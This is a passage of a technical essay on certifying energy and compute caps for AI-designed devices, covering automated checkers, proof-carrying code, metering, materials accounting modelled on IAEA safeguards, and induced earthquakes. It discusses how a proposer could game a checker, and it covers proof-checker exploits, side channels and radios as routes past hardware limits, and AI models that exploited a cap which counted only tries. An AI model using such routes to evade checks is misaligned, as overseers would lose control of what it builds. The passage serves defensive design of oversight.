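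The approval is weaker evidence about the system's internal checker. The system stops searching when a design scores at least 85 out of 100 on an automatic review, and the researchers submitted only their best candidate, which scored 91. One approval can't establish their conclusion that the score predicts professional approval, because nobody knows whether the society would also have approved a design that scored 60. More than half of the score depends on steel use and cost, although the system tests strength and fatigue separately before it accepts a design.

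Unlike the automatic review, the experts could ask questions that the search had not optimised for, and could demand more evidence when an answer did not satisfy them. No fixed program can do this as freely. But expert review is too slow and expensive for thousands of candidates, so an automatic checker must first remove most of them.

### Rules for the checker

For the pipe robot, people should set the cap, system boundary, faults and material data before the search starts, and store them where the proposer can't change them. The checker then calculates every total from the design file. If the proposer supplies anything else, the checker must confirm or ignore it.

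Ordinary code should make the final decision to accept a design, because a mistaken acceptance may let a dangerous one through. A language model can still help by looking for problems, as the coding agent did with the solar panels. It can also safely have the power to reject designs, since a mistaken rejection would only lose a useful one.

Whenever the checker relies on a simulation, separate code should compare the result with a limit set by physical law. If a simulated tapping unit delivers 110 joules, but its battery, spring and hammer hold only 102.5 joules and nothing else supplies energy, the simulator is wrong. The checker should reject the result even if nobody has found the bug yet.

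The checker also needs a result for designs it can't evaluate. The engine that Vyas and Stoev built returns "certified", "impossible" or "unknown", with "unknown" reserved for tasks outside its equations. A checker that enforces a cap has to treat "unknown" as a rejection. For example, it should reject an unfamiliar battery chemistry until someone has burned a few cells and measured the heat.

The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose the checker wrongly passes one bad design in a thousand. If the proposer submits a thousand bad designs and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

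1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A proposer that learns from each rejection may need far fewer attempts to deceive the checker. But feedback also makes such systems useful. When Vyas and Stoev had their engine explain which input to correct and how, the average number of attempts on a difficult DNA task fell from 2.5 to 1.7. One compromise is to give detailed feedback on the routine checks and none on the held-out ones. If the proposer learns the result of a held-out check, people should then treat that check as part of the search and prepare a new one.

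At least one held-out check should use a different method or different software from the search, so that a single error can't affect both. When people discover a new exploit, they should correct the checker and rerun it on every design it has accepted, including any already built.

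## Limits on the computation a device or program can do

The pipe robot needs software to turn the echoes from its tapping unit into a map of cracks. A compute cap can limit how many operations this software performs, how long it runs or how much memory it uses. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013) lists such limits among the first constraints that people should be able to prove about an autonomous system. The system should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and limit its self-improvement so that these constraints keep holding.

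Operations do not convert to running time at a fixed rate. A fast processor may need about a nanosecond to fetch a number it used recently and about a hundred to fetch one from main memory. *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) gives each instruction a weight and adds up the weights over a run. If every weight is 1, the sum counts operations. On a simple processor, each weight can be the longest time the instruction ever takes, so the sum is an upper limit on running time. Processors that keep recent data in a cache generally have no such fixed weights, so a cap on their running time, unlike a cap on operations, also needs a model of the processor.

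### A bound worked out by hand

Suppose part of the robot's program finds the loudest of 1,000 sound readings:

```
i = 0
loudest = 0
while i < 1000:
    if reading[i] > loudest:
        loudest = reading[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Each test, assignment and increase of i counts as one operation. The first two lines take 2 operations. Each pass through the loop takes at most 4: the test of i, the comparison, possibly an assignment, and the increase of i.

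To bound the number of passes, let V = 1000 − i. Whenever the program enters the loop, V is at least 1, and each pass lowers it by exactly 1. V starts at 1,000, so there are at most 1,000 passes, followed by one last test that fails. The total is at most

2 + 1000 × 4 + 1 = 4,003 operations,

whatever the readings are. The expression 4V + 1 does for operations what a storage function does for energy. It is never negative during the loop, and it falls by at least as much as the program spends. If someone deleted the last line, V would stop falling and the proof would fail, as it should, because the loop would then run forever.

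A proposer can supply V as a certificate. The checker must confirm some implications between inequalities, such as that i < 1000 implies V ≥ 1. For harder implications, the certificate also lists a number to multiply each known inequality by before adding them. For example, given x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2x, doubling the first and adding the second gives y ≤ 6. Dall'Olio's checker needs only integer arithmetic for this. Dall'Olio proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that no run of a program can exceed the bound in a certificate the checker accepts.

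Dall'Olio (2026), in *CrossCheck II*, built the method into a compiler that rejects any function marked as real-time unless it finds a bound for every loop in the function. On 29 standard test programs, it found bounds for 142 of 220 loops without hints from a programmer, and 131 of these matched the documented figures exactly. Other bounds were loose. For a program that sorts 256 numbers by repeatedly halving and merging the list, the compiler counted a merge of the whole list for each of 511 calls. The merges at each level of halving add up to only one full merge, and there are eight levels, so this part of the bound is about 64 times too high.

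The certificate describes a simplified version of the program, and nobody has verified the main translation from C++ into that version. As a precaution, a second, simpler translator produces its own description, which the checker compares with the first. This comparison confirmed 152 of the 161 certificates that the checker had accepted for these test programs.

### Costs attached to data

Programmers can also write limits on resource use into a program's types, the labels a compiler uses to track what kind of data each part handles. In *Resource Bound Certification*, Crary and Weirich (2000) presented types that limit running time, where the limit can depend on a function's arguments. A related method infers the bounds automatically and dates to 2003, according to *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis* (Hoffmann and Jost, 2022).

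*Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices* (Aspinall, Gilmore and colleagues, 2005) used this method to limit the memory that downloaded programs use on phones and smart cards. One of the paper's programs reads a list of n numbers written as text, converts them and sorts them. The analysis allots two memory cells to each item. Conversion uses one to store the number, and sorting uses the other to store it again in the sorted list. The program therefore needs at most 2n cells and can reserve them before it starts. The compiler finds the figure 2 by solving a set of linear inequalities. According to *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types* (Grosen, 2023), linear inequalities are enough even when the bound is not linear.

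A program can come with a proof of these bounds. This is called proof-carrying code, and Tegmark and Omohundro build on the idea. In *Mobile Resource Guarantees and Policies*, Aspinall and MacKenzie distinguish a program's guaranteed resource use from the limit set for the device. If a program is guaranteed to use at most 2n memory cells on a list of n items, a phone with 10,000 free cells can accept it for lists of up to 5,000 items.

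### Programs that nobody can bound

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program ever stops. If one existed, people could use it to settle many mathematical conjectures by checking whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever stops. Dall'Olio notes that the problem is undecidable even for loops that only add and multiply whole numbers.

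A checker can decide whether a program stops within a fixed cap on a given input by running it until it stops or exceeds the cap. But each run covers only one input, and a program that reads two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. The practical answer is to require the proposer to supply a proof that the program stays within the cap on every input, and to reject any program without one. The checker then never has to decide whether an arbitrary program stops, but it will reject some good programs.

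That drawback can be substantial. Dall'Olio's compiler certified bounds for 147 of 553 programs from a competition for tools that analyse running time. One of the existing tools found bounds for 288, so at least 141 programs with a known bound got no certificate.

Linux has applied a similar rule for years. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, accepts small extension programs only if a built-in verifier can show that they use memory safely and stop on all inputs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) reports 72 changes that programmers made to safe programs because the verifier had rejected them. In 27 cases, the program had exceeded the verifier's internal limits and the programmers broke it into smaller ones. The developers of one caching program had to split it into seven linked pieces. The split was harmless, but it didn't reduce the total computation, so a cap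 on the total has to cover all the pieces together.

Certificates can allow a verifier to accept some of the programs it would otherwise reject. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte space. The first takes s bytes and the second at most 800 − s, so they always fit. The verifier doesn't track the relation between the two sizes, so it allows up to 800 bytes for each, gets a total of 1,600 and rejects the program. A 33-step, 852-byte proof supplies the missing fact.

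But the program that checks these proofs must also be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an earlier checker, which accepted some steps without checking them. Another bug came from numbers that wrap around when they grow too large. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 64 × 2 gives −128. The researchers exploited such a case to build a 13-step certificate that "proved" any claim. A compute cap could fail in the same way. If a checker counts operations with a 32-bit counter, it will record 4,294,967,301 operations as 5.

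### Stopping a program with a counter

Metering enforces a cap on computation without needing a proof about the program. A counter starts at the cap, goes down with each operation and stops the program at zero. Ethereum, a network whose participants run one another's programs, charges a fee called gas for each instruction. If the gas runs out, the network cancels the program's changes. A robot cannot undo a hammer blow, so its designers need to make sure that it can stop safely at any moment. Aspinall and colleagues object that an aborted run wastes the resources it has already used, and that programmers have to plan for the failure.

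| | Proof before the run | Counter during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Programs it can handle | Only those with a proved bound | Any program |
| What happens at the cap | The program always finishes below it | The program stops, perhaps halfway through a task |
| What people have to trust | The checker and its cost model | The counter, which the program must be unable to change |

A counter also makes a proof easy. If a program subtracts from a counter before every loop and stops at zero, the counter serves as V, and we can bound the program's running time without understanding the rest of it. Cai and colleagues used this method in Keel, their replacement for the faulty checker. Keel sets limits on time and memory, each proportional to the size of the input, and the researchers proved that it always stays within them. Without the counters, they would have had to prove how often entries collide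 in Keel's lookup table, which is much harder.

The counters made checking the ten largest certificates about 2% slower, and no certificate in the tests ran out of budget. Keel also answers the LessWrong objection that verifying an answer uses resources, and that someone must then verify that use. Checking a certificate takes time at most proportional to the lengths of the certificate and the claim, and people need to prove this bound only once.

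Omohundro cautions that such guarantees are exact for programs but only probable for the machines that run them, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. If the counter stands at 1,000, flipping its 41st bit adds about 1.1 trillion operations. Keeping two counters in separate circuits and checking that they agree would catch this error. The Univac I, an early computer, similarly did every calculation twice and compared the results.

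### AI systems that write the program and the proof

By 2026, AI systems could write programs with machine-checked proofs of their time and memory use. Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped develop Keel's code and proofs, including nearly 13,000 lines on time and memory. Cai and colleagues chose the design and the theorems. Lean checks every proof, so they do not rely on the AI tools for correctness.

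In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) let AI models invent the algorithms too. Each algorithm generates a string of zeros and ones, receives its score, and tries again until it finds the best string. To bound the average number of tries, the models had to define a potential like V above and prove that it tends to fall. In 12 of 15 runs, frontier models produced an algorithm with a bound that Lean accepted.

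The bounds are often loose. In one task, the score is the number of correct bits before the first mistake, counted in an order the algorithm doesn't know. For 100 bits, the model's algorithm needs about 6,800 tries on average, but the model proved only that the average is at most 4.2 million. After Lehre supplied one standard inequality, a second run of the model lowered the bound to about 112,000. A bound on the average is also a weak limit on any single run of the algorithm, since with an average of 1,000 tries, up to one run in ten could still take 10,000 or more.

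In two of the 12 successful runs, the models exploited a measure that counted only tries. The task was to find the smallest set of points that touches every line in a network, and Lehre did not expect a good algorithm for networks in general. The models' algorithms used their tries to discover where the lines were, then worked out the answer without further tries and submitted it. Both proofs are correct, but the computation between tries was neither counted nor limited. A compute cap therefore has to count every operation, including those that seem negligible when people write the cap.

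Some theorems about the number of operations a program needs can't be compared with a cap. The robot might use a Fourier transform to split an echo into its frequencies. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, proved in Lean that transforming n readings takes at most a constant times n(log n)^0.99698 operations. Without the value of the constant, nobody can tell whether this bound is below a billion operations for a thousand readings.

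A proof that a program is correct also does not limit how long the program takes to run. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a compiler in which AI models write programs and prove that they meet a specification. One model did this for three programs in 33 minutes, for about $47. The programs were correct but 300 to 400 times slower than those from a more expensive run with another model.

Even under a tight cap on operations, a better algorithm can do far more with the same number of steps. In another of Lehre's tasks, random guessing takes about 6 × 10²⁹ tries for 100 bits, while the number of tries the AI's algorithm needs grows only as the square of the number of bits.

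### Whether an energy cap limits computation

If every operation needed some minimum energy, the robot's 3.6 MJ battery would already cap its computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found such a minimum for erasing information. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which means that they receive heat of at least

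E = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvins, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt can power at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second, and the robot's battery can power at most 1.3 × 10²⁷ in total. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum energy per bit, but if a refrigerator pumps the heat back into a room at 300 kelvins, the energy it uses cancels the saving.

Current chips are far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts. Each operation takes about 250 million times the energy needed to erase one bit, partly because one operation erases many bits. The robot's battery could run such a chip for 86 minutes, long enough for about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

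The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. The robot's battery holds enough energy to run a brain for 50 hours, and the 12,000 joules allowed for the small pump would run one for ten minutes. If someone builds hardware as efficient as the brain, an energy cap that leaves a robot enough power to drive through pipes therefore can't rule out that it also thinks as well as a person.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can avoid erasure by keeping enough information to run backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done this way. The machine computes the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then reverses its steps to clear the intermediate results. In principle, such *reversible computing* could perform any number of operations with a fixed amount of energy. In practice, devices lose energy to resistance, especially when they run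 fast, and they erase bits when they correct errors.

Quantum mechanics limits even reversible computers. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, the number of distinct steps a system can take per second is at most proportional to its energy. For the full mass-energy of the 20-kilogram robot, the limit is about 10⁵² steps per second. This is too high to be a useful cap, as was the limit E = mc² set on energy.

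The checker can get a far tighter bound from the parts list. Suppose the robot's only processor completes at most one instruction per tick of a 100-megahertz clock, and software can't speed up the clock. The robot then executes at most 8.64 × 10¹² instructions a day, whatever program it runs. This is an engineering-model bound, and it holds only if the parts list is complete. Cameras, radios and battery controllers often contain their own processors, so the checker has to include those in the total.

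### Computers outside the boundary

A robot with a radio can use computers that are not on its parts list. In 2020, researchers spent about 2,700 years of processor time finding the two prime factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit number. One of the factors fits in 52 bytes. A robot that received it by radio could confirm the answer with a single division, using almost none of its compute allowance. Limiting how much data the robot may receive would not help much, because a short message can contain the result of a long computation.

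One remedy is to extend the system boundary to include every computer the robot can call on. Dall'Olio's compiler has a similar rule for calls to code it can't examine. It accepts a figure for their resource use only if a person states one, and it lists each such assumption in its report. For a call to an outside computer, the checker could require a stated limit and a counter on that computer to enforce it, and reject any design that lacks either.

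The other remedy, leaving out the radio, assumes that the robot has no other way to communicate. Omohundro expects that a system with a reason to break its constraints will look for situations in which the model of its hardware is wrong. His example is a program that extracted a secret key from another, supposedly isolated program on the same computer by observing its effect on the processor's cache. The circuit that picked up radio signals through its copper tracks had no radio either. If people later copy the robot's recordings to a larger computer for analysis, the operations performed there also count toward the total.

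## Checking that the built object matches the certified design

A certificate applies to a design file, but the factory may build something different. Suppose the pipe robot's battery and its 2 kilograms of polyethylene could together release 168 MJ in a fire, and the rest of the design is glass and other materials that can't burn. That is 32 MJ below the cap of 200 MJ. If the manufacturer replaces one kilogram of the glass with plastic, the robot can release 214 MJ, which exceeds the cap even though the proof about the original design is still correct. The substitution may result from a mistake, a cheaper supplier, or an AI that controls both the design and the factory's machines.

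### What instruments can confirm

| Quantity | Check without opening the robot | Rough error | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total mass | Scale | 1 gram | Plastic in place of an equal mass of glass |
| Dimensions | Calipers or laser scanner | 0.1 mm | Anything inside the casing |
| Composition | X-ray scan | Several percent or worse | Materials that absorb X-rays equally |
| Battery charge | Full discharge through a meter | 1% | A second battery, or capacity that software hides |
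| Gas pressure | Gauge | 1% | A later refill to a higher pressure |
| Number of units | Counting | None | Units built or stored elsewhere |

Weighing the robot at 20 kilograms only limits its chemical energy to about 7,200 MJ, which is 36 times the cap, so the checker also has to confirm the materials. A kilogram of polyethylene takes up more than two and a half times as much space as a kilogram of glass, so anyone who weighs and measures the parts before assembly will notice if it has replaced glass. In a closed casing, the extra plastic may fill a space that the drawings leave empty, where an X-ray scan would show it. Slightly more than a kilogram of aluminium in place of glass would also break the cap, and this swap is harder to find because the two materials have similar densities and absorb X-rays about equally. A metal detector can tell them apart on a workbench, but not inside a robot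 full of motors and wiring.

Discharging the battery through a meter measures only the capacity that the battery's software makes available. In 2016 Tesla sold cars with 75 kWh batteries that software limited to 60 kWh, and owners could pay to unlock the rest. Similarly, a pressure gauge shows only the current pressure. A one-litre bottle of air at 200 times atmospheric pressure can do up to about 86,000 joules of work, and refilling it to 300 times raises this to about 140,000. The checker should therefore calculate the energy at the pressure at which a relief valve opens or, if there is no valve, the pressure at which the bottle bursts.

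Small errors in size can also matter. A coil spring's stiffness grows with the fourth power of the wire's thickness, so wire that is 5% too thick makes the tapping unit's spring 22% stiffer. At the same compression, it stores 3.0 joules instead of 2.5. Loading the spring with a known weight measures the stiffness directly.

Inspectors can count exactly only the robots they can see. To learn about others, they can compare the parts a factory bought with the parts it delivered in robots or still has in stock. If the factory bought 1,200 battery packs, delivered 1,000 robots with one pack each and has 150 packs in stock, 50 packs are missing.

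### How inspectors account for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, makes the same comparison for uranium and plutonium, to check that states don't divert them to weapons. The operator of a plant measures everything it holds at the start and end of a period, usually a year. The *material unaccounted for* is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the inventory at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the inventory at the end. The bracket is the amount that the plant should hold according to its books. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500, ships 480 and ends with 115, its MUF is 5 kilograms.

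Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for countable items, such as fuel rods or battery packs, and any other value calls for an investigation. MUF is rarely zero for powders and liquids, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and material sticks to the equipment.

Whether a discrepancy matters depends on what someone could build with the missing material. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount that might be enough for a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

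At a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects the accounts to have a relative error, or standard deviation, of about 1%. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations above zero. A real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to set it off 95% of the time. The smallest loss that the accounts reliably reveal is therefore

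E = 3.29 × δ × A,

where δ is the relative error and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories.

Two Japanese plants show how this grows with size. The Tokai plant separated 259 kilograms of plutonium in 2004, according to *Data* from Japan's Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC). Japanese utilities expect the much larger Rokkasho plant to separate 6.6 tonnes a year at full capacity (SRS Watch, 2023).

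| | Tokai in 2004 | Rokkasho at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated in a year | 259 kg | 6,600 kg |
| Error of 1% | 2.6 kg | 66 kg |
| Smallest loss that inspectors would detect 95% of the time | 8.5 kg | 217 kg |
| The same loss in significant quantities | 1.1 | 27 |

Someone who took 8 kilograms from Rokkasho over a year would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT that put the smallest detectable loss at Rokkasho even higher, at 246 kilograms. These figures are calculated from design values, not operating experience, because the plant's completion keeps being delayed (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026).

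If Rokkasho took inventory every month, about 550 kilograms would pass through between inventories, and the smallest detectable loss would fall to 18 kilograms, assuming that measuring the inventory itself added no error. But someone could then take a little each month. Adding up the monthly results would reveal this only if the measurement errors were random and partly canceled. If a scale always reads 1% too high, its errors don't cancel, and their total grows every month, as the total stolen does.

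Lyman describes one such discrepancy at a fuel factory in Tokai, where powder collected in the equipment until the MUF reached about 69 kilograms of plutonium in 1994. The operator's instruments could measure this powder only to within about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so even if all of it was there, the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken 8 kilograms. The operator eventually spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

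In 2003, Japan disclosed a much larger shortfall at the nearby plant that separates plutonium. Dawn's *Plutonium 'missing' at Japanese N-plant* (2003) reports that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms since 1977, 206 kilograms less than expected, and that an official blamed mostly poor measurements and miscalculation. Japan later attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 29 to radioactive decay and 12 to discarded fuel casings, leaving 59 unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely.

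The accounts do catch some large losses. At Thorp, a British plant, a pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety instruments were malfunctioning, and the plutonium accounts gave the first sign of the leak, but only after eight months.

Measurement error is a greater problem when the operator is cheating, because an operator who knows the size of the error can take an amount that fits within it. The IAEA also lists cruder methods, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. The robot factory could fill its gap of 50 battery packs by borrowing 50 from a neighbour on the day the inspectors come.

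### Which of the robot's figures rest on trust

The IAEA's accounts distinguish "measured" figures from "labelled" ones, which come from an earlier measurement at another site that nobody has repeated. For the finished robot, the checker can measure the total mass and, if no software hides part of it, the battery's capacity. A 1 kWh battery accounts for 75 MJ of the energy the robot could release and weighs at least about 3.6 kilograms, which leaves up to 16.4 kilograms of other material. If all of that were polyethylene, the robot could release about 830 MJ. The parts list lowers this total to 168 MJ, so the robot meets its cap only if the list is right about most of the robot's material.

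Companies don't always supply honest data. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) reports that Chubu Electric Power falsified data on the earthquake resistance of its Hamaoka nuclear plant. The regulator announced in July 2026 that the company had also tried to cover up evidence after the investigation began.

Inspectors can replace some of this trust by taking a random sample of robots apart. If 5% of the robots exceed the cap, a sample of 59 contains at least one of them with a probability of

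1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

This works only if the manufacturer can't predict which robots the inspectors will choose. It also fails when a single bad robot matters, because a sample of 59 out of 10,000 would include that robot only 0.6% of the time.

An account of the factory's plastic has the same weakness as the plutonium accounts. Ten thousand robots need 20 tonnes of polyethylene, so a 1% error would be 200 kilograms, enough to add 0.7 kilograms to each of about 280 robots and take them all over the cap. Weighing each robot's plastic parts before assembly avoids this, because a 1% error is then 20 grams per robot.

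The owner may also change the robot after the inspection, for example by fitting a larger battery. A seal on the casing can show that someone opened it, but doesn't prevent the change. The IAEA requires states to update a plant's design information when they plan a modification that affects safeguards. For the robot, the checker would have to approve the new design before anyone fitted the battery, and inspectors would have to return from time to time.

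Iran's uranium shows how quickly a measurement can become unreliable. Iran stopped letting the IAEA review its nuclear sites after US and Israeli strikes in June 2025. In November 2026 inspectors still could not verify where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. If it is enriched to 60%, this uranium contains more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA had accurate figures for the uranium, but without access it can't conclude that nobody has diverted any.

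### The dispute over proofs about physical objects

In a 2024 online debate, Andrew Dickson argued, mainly in response to Tegmark and Omohundro, that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees about physical systems in the near future. Dickson started from the point that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to verify the logic of its landing computer. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in that computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

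A proof about the physical world requires an accurate model and complete data about the starting conditions. Dickson considers both unobtainable for the threats that matter most. Proving that a new virus is harmless, for example, would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. As for data, researchers at Google took years to map a cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map required 1.4 petabytes.

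Dickson's last objection is that even if a proof is correct, nobody can easily tell whether the finished machine is the one the proof describes, free of hidden circuits and manufacturing defects. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee needs intensive and continuous physical inspection.

Omohundro agreed with many of the specific points but replied that people don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Engineers already build bridges that last for centuries by following precise rules about loads and materials. They could write these rules in a language such as Lean, and an AI could supply a proof that its bridge follows them. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or an expert. Under Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis, a machine would make only sequences that an authority has approved with a digital signature, and would erase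 its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering. The proposal doesn't involve proving which sequences are harmless.

One participant objected that bridge rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could satisfy every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro accepted that today's rules probably would not withstand a powerful adversary, and proposed proving safety against every action that a specified class of adversaries could take.

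An energy cap avoids much of this difficulty because the cap is itself the claim to be proved. A robot that actually meets it can't release more than 200 MJ, whatever its designer intended. Bridge rules ensure strength only indirectly, so a designer can exploit them by following the rules without making the bridge strong. The proof of the energy cap also rests on conservation of energy, so it doesn't require simulating what the robot will do.

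The starting conditions are just as manageable, since the checker needs only a few masses and heat values and can allow for errors in them. Even if the battery could release 15% more heat and the robot contained 5% more plastic than the certificate assumes, the total would be 184 MJ, still below the cap.

Dickson's objection about the finished machine applies to narrow claims too. Omohundro's answer is to keep trustworthy records of each component's manufacture and maintenance, and to build in tamper sensors. But a digital signature proves only who signed a record, and Chubu Electric could have signed its false data. The tamper sensors are physical devices too, so somebody has to check them. Still, a narrow claim makes the inspection much easier. A hidden circuit could change what the robot does, but a few grams of electronics can't add 32 MJ, so an inspector checking only the energy cap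 can ignore the transistors and look for fuel.

Dickson has the stronger argument when the claim is as broad as "does no harm". In Omohundro's approach to DNA, the authority that signs the sequences judges whether they are harmful. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The same speaker welcomes the use of AI to write formally verified software. Omohundro expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, as they did for Keel. This doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because a proof doesn't establish that its model and data are correct.

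Another participant in the debate showed that the difficulty arises even in software, where people can know every bit. Programmers can prove that a program does what they want, but to prove that it never triggers a fault in a database server elsewhere on the internet, they would need a description of every server it might reach, including undiscovered faults.

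## How a small device can release, redirect or gather more energy than it holds

The main objection to capping the energy of a design is that a device can stay within its cap and still set off a much larger store of energy nearby. Suppose inspectors have confirmed that the pipe robot can release at most 168 MJ, even in a fire. If it drives into a cellar where gas has leaked, a spark from its motor could set off an explosion, whose energy would come from the gas.

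Conservation of energy shows what the cap leaves open. Over any stated interval,

E_total ≤ E_device + E_in + E_surroundings.

E_total is all the energy released in the device and around it. E_device is the energy that can leave the device itself, E_in is the energy that people, cables or sunlight bring in from farther away, and E_surroundings is the extractable energy of everything the device can affect. A cap limits only E_device and E_in. E_surroundings depends on the device's location. It may be close to zero on a bare concrete floor, but a reservoir of 100 million cubic metres, at an average height of 50 metres above the valley, holds about 49 million MJ, nearly 300,000 times as much as the robot.

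A *trigger* is a small input that starts the release of energy already stored elsewhere, and the *release ratio* compares the two:

R = energy released / energy of the trigger.

If a one-joule spark ignites a cubic metre of natural gas, the gas releases about 38 million joules, so the ratio of energy released to trigger energy, R, is 38 million. In a room without gas, R for the same spark is zero. Ratios multiply along a chain. If a trigger releases a thousand times its own energy, and that energy sets off a second store that releases a thousand times more, R for the whole chain is a million.

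A checker can't bound the damage by multiplying a device's energy cap by a fixed ratio, because the ratio of energy released to energy supplied isn't constant. A spark below a gas's ignition threshold releases none of the gas's energy. A spark with ten times the threshold energy releases no more than one that just reaches the threshold, so its ratio is ten times lower.

### Earthquakes set off by pumped water

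Geothermal projects have provided figures for both the trigger and the release. To get heat out of deep rock, engineers pump in water at high pressure, which opens cracks so that more water can circulate. The rock already stores energy, because the slow movement of the Earth's plates bends it like a spring. Friction holds the two sides of a fault in place as long as

τ < f × (σ − p),

where τ is the stress pushing the sides past each other, σ the stress pressing them together, p the water pressure in the fault and f the coefficient of friction. Pumping raises p and so weakens the friction. When the fault slips, much of the energy may come from the bent rock and not from the pumps.

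In December 2006, engineers pumped 11,500 cubic metres of water into a well 5 kilometres deep in Basel, Switzerland. Eaton and Boroumand, in *Estimating energy balance for hydraulic fracture stimulations*, multiplied the pressure by the flow rate and added up the result over the six days, which gave 726.5 gigajoules (GJ, billions of joules). They calculated the energy that each earthquake sent out as seismic waves from its magnitude M:

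log₁₀ E = 1.5 M + 4.8.

An earthquake one magnitude higher radiates about 32 times as much energy. The largest earthquake, of magnitude 3.4, radiated about 8 GJ. All the earthquakes together, including an estimate for those too small to record, radiated 51.9 GJ, or 7.1% of the energy pumped in.

The rock could have contributed energy even though the ratio is only 0.07, because seismic waves carry away only a small part of the energy that a slipping fault releases. Most of the rest heats and breaks rock. The total energy released is roughly the stress on the fault times the slip times the area that slips. With typical values of 30 million pascals for the stress and 30 billion for the stiffness of the rock, this comes to about 20 times the radiated energy. At Basel that would be about 1,000 GJ, more than the pumps supplied. The figure of 726.5 GJ for the energy from the pumps may also be too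 high, since it implies an average pressure of 63 million pascals, about twice the highest pressure at the top of the well.

Eaton and Boroumand also suspect that the rock added energy. When companies fracture rock for oil and gas in western Canada, the earthquakes usually radiate far less than 1% of the energy injected, so Basel's 7.1% is unusually high. In *Seismic moment and injection efficiency evolution during EGS projects*, Bentz, Kwiatek and colleagues (2020) compiled the same ratio, which they call seismic injection efficiency, for injections in Europe, Australia, South Korea and El Salvador. This release ratio counts only the energy radiated as seismic waves, so the rock can release substantial energy even when the ratio is below 1.

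Earthquakes continued at Basel after the operator stopped the pumps. The operator had a "stop light" plan, with a set response to each level of shaking. After a widely felt earthquake of magnitude 2.6 on 8 December, the operator stopped pumping earlier than the plan required. Earthquakes of magnitude 2.7 and 3.4 followed later that day, while engineers were preparing to lower the pressure in the well.

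The earthquake near Pohang, South Korea, on 15 November 2017 was much larger. Estimates of its magnitude are 5.4 or 5.5, which correspond to about 7,900 or 11,200 GJ of energy in seismic waves. The geothermal project there had injected roughly as much water as the one in Basel. The pressure at the top of the wells peaked at about 90 million pascals. Even if all of the roughly 12,000 cubic metres had gone in at that pressure, the pumps would have supplied only about 1,100 GJ.

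| | Basel, 2006 | Pohang, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest earthquake | 3.4 | 5.4 or 5.5 |
| Energy pumped in | 726.5 GJ | At most about 1,100 GJ |
| Energy radiated as seismic waves | 51.9 GJ | 7,900–11,200 GJ |
| Release ratio, waves only | 0.07 | At least 7 |
| Rough total released by the faults | 1,000 GJ | 160,000–220,000 GJ |
| Release ratio, total | 1.4 | At least 140 |

The earthquake came about two months after the last injection, so a cap on the energy released within 24 hours of pumping would not have included it.

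### Why a limit on the water did not limit the earthquake

Before Pohang, some geologists had hoped that the amount of injected water would limit the size of the earthquakes. The geophysicist Art McGarr derived such a limit in 2014:

M₀ ≤ 2 × G × V.

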